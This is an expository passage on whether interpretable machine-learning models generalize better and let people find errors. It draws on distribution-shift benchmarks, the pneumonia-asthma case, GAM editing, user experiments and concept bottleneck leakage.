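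Miller and colleagues found that, for many shifts between the original and new data, a model's accuracy on the original data predicted its accuracy on the new data almost perfectly. They trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, and tested them on new photos that other researchers had gathered in a similar way. When they plotted new accuracy against original accuracy, with the scale stretched near 0% and 100%, all the models lay close to one straight line (R² = 0.997). The simple methods were on the same line as the deep networks, and changing a model's size or complexity penalty moved it along the line but not off it. A simple model was therefore about as accurate on the new photos as a complex model with the same original accuracy.

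Miller and colleagues found that accuracy was clearly lower on the new data but still predictable. Ben-David and colleagues' limit does not predict this pattern, because it allows target error to vary widely whenever the two domains are far apart.

They offer a partial explanation based on an idealized case. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions around opposite centers, and the shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the centers in a random direction. With many features, every linear classifier that does not depend on this direction then satisfies approximately

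$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the stretching of the scale. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, as in one of their simulations, an original accuracy of 95% becomes about 88%, 80% becomes 72% and 60% becomes 57%. The least accurate model loses the fewest points, but it is still the worst one to use after the shift. A claim that simple models "degrade less" may therefore be true of the drop in accuracy and misleading about the number of errors.

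The pattern had exceptions. Models that detected tumors in tissue images with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photos weakened the relation to an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photos. For wildlife photos from new cameras, networks first trained on a large general collection followed a different line from the rest.

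In the idealized case, a ridge penalty makes linear classifiers more robust to noise of the first kind, so simplicity can help against some shifts. But this case assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier relies on, which is false if the model relies on a spurious pattern and the shift breaks it. This can matter a great deal, since Sagawa and colleagues found that large models had higher worst-group errors than smaller ones even though their average errors were lower.

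None of this tests readability directly. A logistic regression on thousands of pixel values is a simple function, but people cannot usefully read it.

### Shifts in tabular data

Tabular data are closer to the loan and medical decisions that advocates of transparent models have in mind. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, each with a known shift between the training and test data. For example, they trained models to predict hospital readmission and tested them on patients admitted from a different source. The best standard method lost as little as 1.25 percentage points of accuracy when predicting incomes in a new region, and as much as 34.49 points when predicting pupils' answers at new schools.

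Accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81 across all methods and tasks, perhaps partly because some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift. No method consistently did better than gradient boosting. Methods designed for robustness sometimes had smaller drops in accuracy, but mostly because they were less accurate before the shift, as in the arithmetic above.

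The size of the drop was more closely related to the task than to the method. It correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how common each label was, such as the share of borrowers who repaid. If few borrowers defaulted in the training data and many do in use, every method trained on the old data starts from a default rate that is too low.

The 19 methods Gardner and colleagues tested were gradient boosting, various neural networks and special training procedures for such networks. None was a logistic regression, GAM or single decision tree. The results are evidence against the general idea that more accurate models are more fragile, but they don't show how a transparent model would have done. One of the tasks uses the FICO loan data, for which Xin and colleagues listed about 81,000 near-optimal small trees. On that task, the best standard method lost 22.58 points when the shift changed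 the borrowers' risk level. Testing the small trees on the same shift would directly show whether they do better.

### Programs compared with neural networks

The most direct claims that readable models generalize better come from research on sequential decisions, such as steering a car. A programmatic policy is a program, written in a restricted language, that chooses an action in each situation. Several studies found that such programs coped with new situations in which neural networks failed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four of these studies in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that much of the difference came from how the earlier researchers had trained the networks.

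On the training tracks of a car-racing simulator, the earlier networks drove faster than the programs, but they crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the problem, because a car that never had to slow down in training will fail on sharper turns. So they halved the part of the reward that favors speed along the track and trained new networks. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds and the share of the new networks that completed each unfamiliar track.

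| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

These shares leave out the networks that never learned the training track. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. Speed does not fully explain the results. The program was faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-1, yet all three programs in the earlier study completed both new tracks, while some of the cautious networks did not.

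Another study used a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, whereas one type of network received the whole grid. That network solved small mazes perfectly but never solved one on a 100-by-100 grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the neighboring cells and the robot's last action. This network performed perfectly on large grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs. With so little information, the network could learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

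The restriction that helped in this case was on the inputs, and the developers could impose it on a network just as well as on a program. It is the same kind of restriction as deleting a feature. Rajabpour and colleagues think the restriction works by removing features that are spuriously correlated with the right action.

In a third task, a car had to leave a parking space, and the space was tighter in the test than in training. The networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, and the programs' from 26% to 16%. The programs generalized far better as measured by the drop, although the networks succeeded slightly more often in the test. However, two of the 30 programs, and none of the 15 networks, solved all 100 test cases.

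Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better at tasks that require a certain kind of memory. They designed a maze with too few walls for wall-following to work, so the agent has to remember where it has been. Their networks scored about 0.1 out of 1 on both small and large mazes. FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, produced a standard search algorithm that scored 1.0 on both. The comparison is only a proof of concept, because they ran FunSearch once and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

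FunSearch wrote its program in Python, which can express almost any algorithm, so its success did not come from choosing among a small number of functions. It succeeded because the class contained a function that was right for mazes of every size (in Ben-David and colleagues' terms, λ was zero) and FunSearch found it.

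## Whether people find errors by reading a model

According to premise 3, people who read a transparent model can find its spurious components and remove them. In the best-known case, researchers read models that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and found a rule that could have sent seriously ill patients home. Such cases prove that reading can work, but not how many faults readers miss. In four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, seeing a model's formula never made people better at correcting its large mistakes, and in three it made them worse. However, those participants judged one prediction at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers examined a whole model before anyone used it.

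### The pneumonia models

In the 1990s, a project in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models for this purpose. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died in hospital. Each record had 46 features, such as age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

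For each model, Cooper and colleagues took the patients with the lowest predicted risk, from the lowest 10% up to the lowest 60%, and counted how many had died. At every level, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Fewer than 1.5% of the patients in each model's lowest-risk 30% died. The researchers estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model would take at least 27,000 test patients, and in one case 2.6 million. The models differed much more in size. The smallest had ten parameters and the neural network about 600, while the rule-based models averaged 204 rules.

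*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rules worked. One rule labels patients low risk if they are under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood is above 47.5. Another labels patients high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60. The developers could set how much worse it was to label a dying patient low risk than to label a survivor high risk. When they made it 30 times worse, the rules labeled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died, which matched the 1% death rate the project's doctors were aiming for.

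But all 1,521 patients had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their rules predicted death among hospital patients, and that using them to send people home assumed low-risk patients would do as well there as in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption. They pointed out that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, which would be unethical because some very ill people would be treated at home who would have done better in hospital.

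### The rule that asthma lowers risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-based program that learned from patient records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for people who stay at home. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have withheld that treatment.

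The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and Caruana and colleagues are certain that these had also learned that asthma lowers risk. The team knew several ways to correct this, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but which they could correct by changing a single weight.

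The decision reduced predictive performance, which Caruana and colleagues measure by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 14,199 patients, logistic regression scored about 0.02 less than the best networks. On the project's other dataset, it scored 0.77 and a network scored 0.86. That dataset is apparently the one used in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where it had only 1,601 training cases.

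Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger dataset with newer methods, including a GA²M, which is a GAM with added terms for pairs of features. People can view each pair term as a colored map.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA²M | 0.858 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes the new model as equal to the best neural networks of the 1990s. The GA²M also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its asthma curve showed this clearly.

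The case has some gaps as evidence for premise 3. Neither Ambrosino's paper nor Cooper's 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule. Caruana, who worked on the project, reported it about 20 years later. His account omits who noticed the rule and how many other rules that person read. The rule-based models in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules, far more than advocates of transparent models recommend. If the asthma rule came from a model of that size, the reader found it because it could be understood without the other rules.

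In this case, the rules revealed a problem in the data, and the team inferred that the networks had it too. This suggests that a developer could train a transparent model just to find such problems, correct for them, and then deploy an opaque model. The Pittsburgh team's objection still applies, since the opaque model may have learned other patterns that the transparent one did not.

### Whether the pattern was spurious

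The asthma pattern was real and accurately recorded, so a hospital could rightly use it to forecast how many pneumonia patients would die next winter under its usual care. The pattern becomes dangerous only when the hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that care. Because the definition of a spurious component refers to the conditions of use, the same rule is spurious for admissions but sound for forecasting.

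Admission decisions depend on how much a patient would gain from being in hospital. Estimating that gain requires two death rates for each group, one with admission and one without. The figures below are invented.

| | Death rate in hospital | Death rate at home | Deaths prevented by admitting 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| Patients without asthma | 11% | 13% | 2 |

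Hospital records contain only the first column. A model that predicts that column perfectly will rank patients with asthma as safer, although they have ten times as much to gain from admission. More records from the same hospitals would not change this ranking, because the model already predicts the first column correctly.

Removing the asthma effect is likely to lower the model's test accuracy, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. A developer who accepts only changes that improve test accuracy would therefore keep the dangerous rule.

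Data on people who stayed at home would help. The 2005 study included such patients and followed everyone for 30 days. But doctors decided who stayed at home and presumably chose patients with mild asthma, so even these records may understate the danger to other patients with asthma.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that deploying a predictive model changes how an institution makes decisions, and so can change the outcomes the model was trained to predict. They want developers to judge such models by their effects on decisions and outcomes as well as their accuracy on past data.

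For premise 3, this means nobody could have identified the fault from the rule alone. The reader had to know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, that hospitals treat these patients differently, and that doctors would use the model for admissions. A statistician without this knowledge might have reported the rule as a discovery.

### What else the curves revealed

The Caruana model has 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. Besides asthma, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients get care earlier or get more of it. They recommend investigating these terms before removing them.

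The 1990s team had readable models of the same data but had not recognized either problem. Those models may not have contained the two patterns. If they did, the readers who caught the asthma rule missed two similar patterns.

Other oddities came from the way hospitals recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was high for very slow and very fast rates and flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database used 0 for both normal and unmeasured rates, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. If another hospital entered a normal pulse as 75, the model would use a part of its curve for which it had no training data. Test patients from the original database would not have exposed this problem, because their normal rates were also recorded as 0.

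The age curve was harder to interpret. Risk was flat up to age 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. Risk also appeared to fall after 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to the small number of patients that old. They could raise these questions only because they could see the curve, but they could not answer them from the curve alone.

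Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA²M to predict which of a hospital's patients would return within 30 days of going home. It used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms, too many for an expert to examine carefully. They therefore looked at individual patients and listed the terms that raised each one's risk most. For one patient at very high risk, the top terms were steroids, several chemotherapy drugs and a drug for nausea, which suggested a cancer that was not responding to treatment. This can help a doctor understand one prediction, but people will find a harmful term this way only if they happen to look at a patient it affects.

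The readers did notice some unexpected patterns. A small number of recent outpatient visits raised the risk of returning, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the people with that many visits were dialysis patients, whom the hospital already saw once or twice a week. The curve looked wrong but had a reasonable explanation, and straightening it would probably have made the model worse.

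### Editing a curve or retraining the model

A GAM adds up separate terms, so a developer can change one curve without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues also shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which lets them delete a term without biasing the predictions as a whole.

Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and the asthma term adds −0.45 to their scores and +0.05 to everyone else's. A patient with asthma whose total score is −2.5 has a predicted risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term raises the score to −2.05 and the risk to 11.4%. If doctors instead redraw the term so that asthma adds 0.5, the score is −1.55 and the risk is 17.5%. The doctors cannot tell from the hospital records which is right, so they have to choose the size of the effect from other knowledge. If they delete the term, they are still choosing a size, because they are assuming that asthma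 makes no difference to patients at home.

In a GA²M, the developer also has to check the pair terms. For example, a term that combined asthma with age could still lower the predicted risk for some patients with asthma after the developer removed the main asthma term.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets doctors and data scientists make such edits by dragging parts of a curve on a screen. The team includes Caruana and physicians at NYU Langone Health. In their example, doctors expect the risk of dying from pneumonia to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, so they replace the model's uneven curve with a smooth one. One panel immediately shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy, and another shows which kinds of patients it affects. A third keeps a history of edits and the editors' reasons, so that others can review and undo them. A later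 paper, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), calls the tool the first to give users total control of a model's behavior.

With that control, an editor can introduce a mistake as easily as remove one. In Caruana and colleagues' model, age adds 0.20 to the score at 82 and 0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.15 would raise a 10% risk to 11.4%. Smoothing out the jump between those ages improves the model if the jump is an accident of the sample, but it hides a fact the hospital should know about if patients over 85 really do fare worse, perhaps because doctors treat them differently. The accuracy panel would help only a little, because such a small change hardly affects overall accuracy.

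Retraining is a better way to settle that question. Caruana and colleagues suggest training the model on another sample of patients to see whether the jump at 86 comes back. If the jump were an accident of the sample, it would usually disappear. The asthma pattern would come back every time because the hospitals' treatment produces it, so retraining cannot expose it.

Retraining is also a poor way to remove the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues list three options for a neural network, in which nobody can edit one term on its own. One is to leave all patients with asthma out of the training data, but the model would then have no information about how dangerous pneumonia is for them. Another is to record all patients with asthma as having died, but this would treat intensive treatment as equivalent to death.

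Their remaining option is to delete the asthma feature, which might achieve nothing in this dataset. The records list ten diseases, including asthma, and how many of the ten each patient has. Asthma can therefore be recovered by subtracting the other nine diseases from the total. Even a logistic regression could do this, since it only requires addition and subtraction, and doing so would improve its fit to the training data. Combined with the other nine features, the disease count is an unusually exact proxy for asthma.

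Editing the curve after training largely avoids this problem, as it did in the example of the acquired employees, but the asthma effect will return whenever the hospital retrains the model.

### Experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing the inside of a model helps people use it. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before each. Americans recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model.

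The researchers varied how they presented a linear regression model. Half of the participants who had a model saw one that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other half saw one that used eight. Within each half, some participants saw a clear model, with all its weights, and others saw a black box that gave only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same eight features, and the models gave the same predictions for all but one apartment, so any difference between these four groups came from the presentation. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model.

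After ten practice apartments, participants in the first experiment saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's errors. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

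People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions, so they understood how it worked. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model was more accurate than they were.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people with a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did. The apartment was invented, so it had no true price. But all four groups with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, and the groups with clear models gave the highest. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, where the researchers knew the sale price, people with a clear model also made larger errors than people with a black box.

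| Experiment | Participants | Change in the design | Effect of a clear model on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American homes | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants received a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

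The second experiment ruled out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the explanation. The third hinted at the cause. When participants first studied each apartment without a model, those who later saw a clear model corrected its mistakes as well as the others did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two explanations. The weights on the screen may have distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. Or people with a clear model may have correctly guessed the high price it would predict in the previous step, and then stayed close to that guess. In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the guessing step and showed half of the participants a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with a clear model still did worse without the message, so the guessing step cannot be the whole explanation. The gap almost disappeared when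 people saw the message, which supports the idea that the weights had distracted them, though the experiment did not measure attention directly.

Too much detail also seemed to hurt people's judgment of ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions, followed them least and made the largest errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but both experiments gave the same result.

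They recommend that software warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and perhaps hide the model's details until someone asks for them. None of these measures requires a transparent model. The warning resembles Varshney and Alemzadeh's advice that people always examine cases with a rare combination of features. In the fourth experiment, the warning also improved estimates overall.

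### Users of a prediction and auditors of a model

Advocates of transparent models can reply that these experiments did not test premise 3, which is about experts who read the whole model, look for parts that will fail, and change them before anyone relies on a prediction. The participants were laypeople who had to decide whether to accept a single price. They could not change the model and were not asked to look for faults in it.

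The way Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the traps supports this reply. They read the model's weights and easily saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been much harder with a black box. The formula helped them find the fault that made the price wrong, even though it did not help laypeople correct the price. The researchers accept that results might have been different with data scientists, medical experts or other kinds of models.

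One fault in a model with two features is weak evidence of how well experts find faults in a model with 56 terms. The pneumonia case is also limited, because it records the faults that readers found but not those they missed. Caruana and his colleagues also knew about the asthma effect before they trained the new model, so finding it again did not test whether they could discover errors by reading the model.

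A direct test would be to plant known faults in several models and ask experts to find them. Some experts would get a transparent model, and others an opaque one with the usual diagnostic tools. The researchers would count the planted faults each group found and the sound patterns each group wanted to remove. Suppose 3 of a model's 50 terms are harmful, and an expert flags 2 of them along with 8 sound ones. Removing all 10 could easily do more harm than good, even though the expert found most of the faults. Neither the pneumonia work nor the apartment experiments provides such counts.

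Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, imagines a medical model trained on a million patients that scores an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He says that even this model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma rule is a good argument for this, because no test on the hospitals' own records could have revealed the danger.

Reading cannot replace testing, however. Liu and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against patients' outcomes and found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Someone who read every term of such a model might find each one reasonable and still not know how often the model's overall score was wrong. Testing in a new place is most useful for finding errors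 like these, which look plausible on paper. Reading helps most with faults that the test data share with the training data.

Software can also direct the reader's attention. Wei and colleagues' maximum-deviation search found the strange dip in the capital-loss curve without anyone looking at a plot, but an expert still had to decide whether the dip was a fault.

### What the reader and the model need

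Readers can judge a curve only if they know what the feature means, including how it was recorded. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of 0 meant either a normal pulse or no measurement. A value of 0 for the urea blood test likewise meant either a normal result or no test, and the model gave patients with that value a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues think doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The model may therefore rely partly on the doctors' judgment, and that information would be lost if a hospital started testing everyone.

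The reader also has to know the field. The curves for asthma, chest pain and outpatient visits all ran against expectation. Telling which were errors required knowing how hospitals treat these patients, which the model's developers may not know.

The model must have few enough terms for someone to examine them all. When a model has thousands of terms, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by importance, such as by how much the AUC drops without each one. But a term that affects one patient in a thousand hardly changes the AUC, even if it is deadly for that patient. They also mention sorting by the most a term can add to or subtract from anyone's prediction, which would bring such a term nearer the top.

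Using too few terms can also cause errors and make them harder to notice. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared methods of training GAMs on real and simulated data and found that GAMs that use only a few features can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. For example, someone reading a model without an asthma term has no asthma curve to question, and may not notice that the model treats patients with asthma like everyone else.

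Finally, the curves should not depend on which algorithm the developer used. Chang and colleagues found that different algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs with different or even contradictory curves. They considered GAMs built from small trees the most trustworthy overall. Caruana and colleagues saw a milder disagreement between algorithms on the pneumonia data. A GAM made of splines, which are smooth curves, showed the same broad trends as their tree-based model but missed some detail and was less accurate.

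The pneumonia data show how two models can contradict each other without differing in a single prediction. Let $d_1$ to $d_{10}$ be 1 or 0 depending on whether the patient has each of the ten diseases, and let n be the number of diseases, so that n is the sum of the ten. If disease i adds $w_i$ to the score and each unit of n adds v, then for any number c

$$(w_1+c)d_1+\dots+(w_{10}+c)d_{10}+(v-c)n=w_1d_1+\dots+w_{10}d_{10}+vn$$

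Anyone can therefore add c to all ten disease terms and subtract it from the count without changing the model's output.

Suppose that one model adds −0.3 for asthma and 0.1 for each disease in the count, so a patient who has only asthma gets −0.2. With c = 0.4, asthma adds 0.1 and each disease in the count adds −0.3, which again makes −0.2. A doctor who reads the first model will see that asthma lowers the risk and object. In the second, asthma raises the risk, as the doctor expects, but having more diseases appears to lower it. The doctor may notice that too, but it does not show that the error concerns asthma.

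Deleting the asthma term also has opposite effects on the two models. In the first, it raises the patient's total from −0.2 to 0.1, so asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. In the second, it lowers the total from −0.2 to −0.3, which makes the error worse. Developers can prevent this ambiguity by removing the disease count before training, so that each disease affects the score only through its own term.

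## Transparent forms for images and text

The earlier examples used features that people can understand one at a time, such as age or missed payments. A single pixel or word means little without its context. Developers therefore usually let an opaque network turn an image or text into meaningful features, and restrict only the steps that follow. These steps can be as readable as a scoring system, but a spurious component can still go unnoticed in the network before them. OpenAI has restricted the inside of small language models more thoroughly, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation.

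### What people can read when the input is raw

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish tabular data, where each feature is meaningful, from raw data such as images, sound and text. They drop the usual requirement of sparsity for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. They recommend neural networks that compare an image with known cases or keep different concepts separate inside the network.

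They also distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones. A small decision tree is fully interpretable. The image models below are only partially interpretable, because a person can tell which prediction certain intermediate values will lead to, but not which images will produce those values.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

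A concept bottleneck model has to express an image in terms of named concepts before it makes a prediction. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarize it as two functions in a row:

$$x\;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\;c\;\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}\;y$$

In an invented example, x is a chest X-ray and y is whether the patient needs intensive care.

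1. A neural network φ, the concept detector, gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. For one patient, it outputs 0.9 for fluid in the lungs and 0.2 for an enlarged heart.
2. A simple rule ψ combines the scores. Here the log-odds are −3 + 5 × fluid + 1 × enlarged heart, which gives 1.7, or a probability of 85%.

The restriction applies to ψ, which anyone can read. The detector φ is an ordinary deep network and remains opaque. To train it, developers need images labeled for every concept and for the final outcome.

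The design lets a person correct the value the model gives a concept. If a doctor looks at the X-ray, sees no fluid and changes the 0.9 to 0, the predicted probability falls to 6%. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite Koh's experiments on knee X-rays, in which such corrections by experts substantially improved predictions of osteoarthritis. They add that the method depends on expert-chosen concepts, which often do not carry over to another task or even another dataset.

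### A shortcut inside the concept detector

Suppose the training data comes from a hospital that X-rays its weakest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of the image. The machine X-rayed 95% of the patients with fluid in their lungs and 5% of those without. A detector could base its fluid score only on the mark, giving 0.9 when the mark is present and 0.1 when it is absent. This detector would be right on 95% of test images from the same hospital.

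A second hospital uses portable machines for everyone, and 200 of its 1,000 patients have fluid. The detector gives all 1,000 a score of 0.9. If their enlarged-heart scores are all 0.2, the model predicts an 85% probability of intensive care for each patient, including the 800 without fluid.

Doctors who read the final rule would find nothing wrong with it, because fluid in the lungs is a reason for concern. If a GAM had used the type of machine as a feature, they could have seen the effect of that term and deleted it. The concept model has no such term, and deleting the fluid term would remove a sound concept along with the shortcut. A doctor could still notice the problem by comparing concept scores with X-rays, and a developer could test the detector on images where fluid and machine type are unrelated. Both are checks on an opaque network, so premise 2 fails for the detector and premise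 3 applies only to the final rule.

### How a prototype network works

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Chen, Rudin and others published a well-known version, ProtoPNet, in 2019. To identify the species of a bird, it takes four steps:

1. A neural network divides the photo into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers, z.
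2. The model holds a set of prototypes. Each prototype p is the list of numbers for a patch of some training photo, such as the red throat of one particular bird.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest patch in the new photo and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. A linear rule adds up the weighted scores for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest total.

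The similarity score for a prototype is

$$s=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.2, and one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

Users can see which patch matched which prototype and how many points the match added. The last two steps are simple, but step 3 measures distances between lists of numbers that only the network in step 1 can produce. Two patches that both show a red throat may be close because of the color or because both photos have the same blur, and the display would look the same in either case. A prototype network therefore has the same weakness as a concept bottleneck model and, unlike that model, doesn't name the property that two patches are supposed to share.

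### What concept scores carry besides the concept

The X-ray detector predicted the right concept from the wrong evidence. A concept score may also contain information that does not belong to the concept, a problem researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognize men in photos and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

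Leakage is possible because a score can take many values, while the concept is only present or absent. For example, suppose 100 patients all have fluid in their lungs, and half of them need intensive care. A rule that uses only the concept's true value makes the same prediction for every patient, so it is right about 50. But if developers train the detector partly on the final outcome, it may learn to give 0.90 to patients who need intensive care and 0.80 to the others. Both scores round to "fluid present", so the detector's concept accuracy is 100%. A final rule that predicts intensive care above 0.85 is then right about all 100 patients, because the scores contain information beyond whether fluid is present.

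Leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose a doctor reviews a patient with a score of 0.80, agrees that there is fluid, and enters the true value of 1. The prediction then switches to intensive care, which the patient does not need. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that human edits may lower the accuracy of a leaking model.

### Measuring leakage and reducing it

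*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as a model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. In the example, that is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points. Outside artificial data, developers rarely know the best possible predictor. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* instead trains two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the model's scores, and compares their performance.

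Other measures use information theory. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that task leakage occurs when a predicted concept $\hat{C}$ carries more information about the label Y than the true concept C does:

$$I(\hat{C};Y)>I(C;Y)$$

For the 100 patients, the true concept carries 0 bits of information about who needs intensive care, while the score carries 1 bit. Scores can also reveal more about one another than the true concepts reveal about each other, which is called interconcept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defined numerical measures for both kinds of leakage, with zero meaning none, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied them to four types of concept model.

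| Model type | Excess information about the label | Excess information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from a single training run of each model. The energy-based model's near-zero leakage scores don't show that it is safe, because it predicts the label directly from the image rather than from its concepts. A developer who chose a model by leakage score alone would pick this one, even though its concepts matter least to the prediction.

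*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) looked for hidden information in models trained on bird photos. In concept embedding models, a classifier trained on the internal lists of numbers was more accurate than one trained on the visible concept scores, by 5.30 percentage points in an easier setting and 16.34 in a harder one. The lists therefore contain information about the species that the scores do not. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the model's own final rule uses that information, so the audit also compared the model's accuracy with that of a classifier trained on its concept scores.

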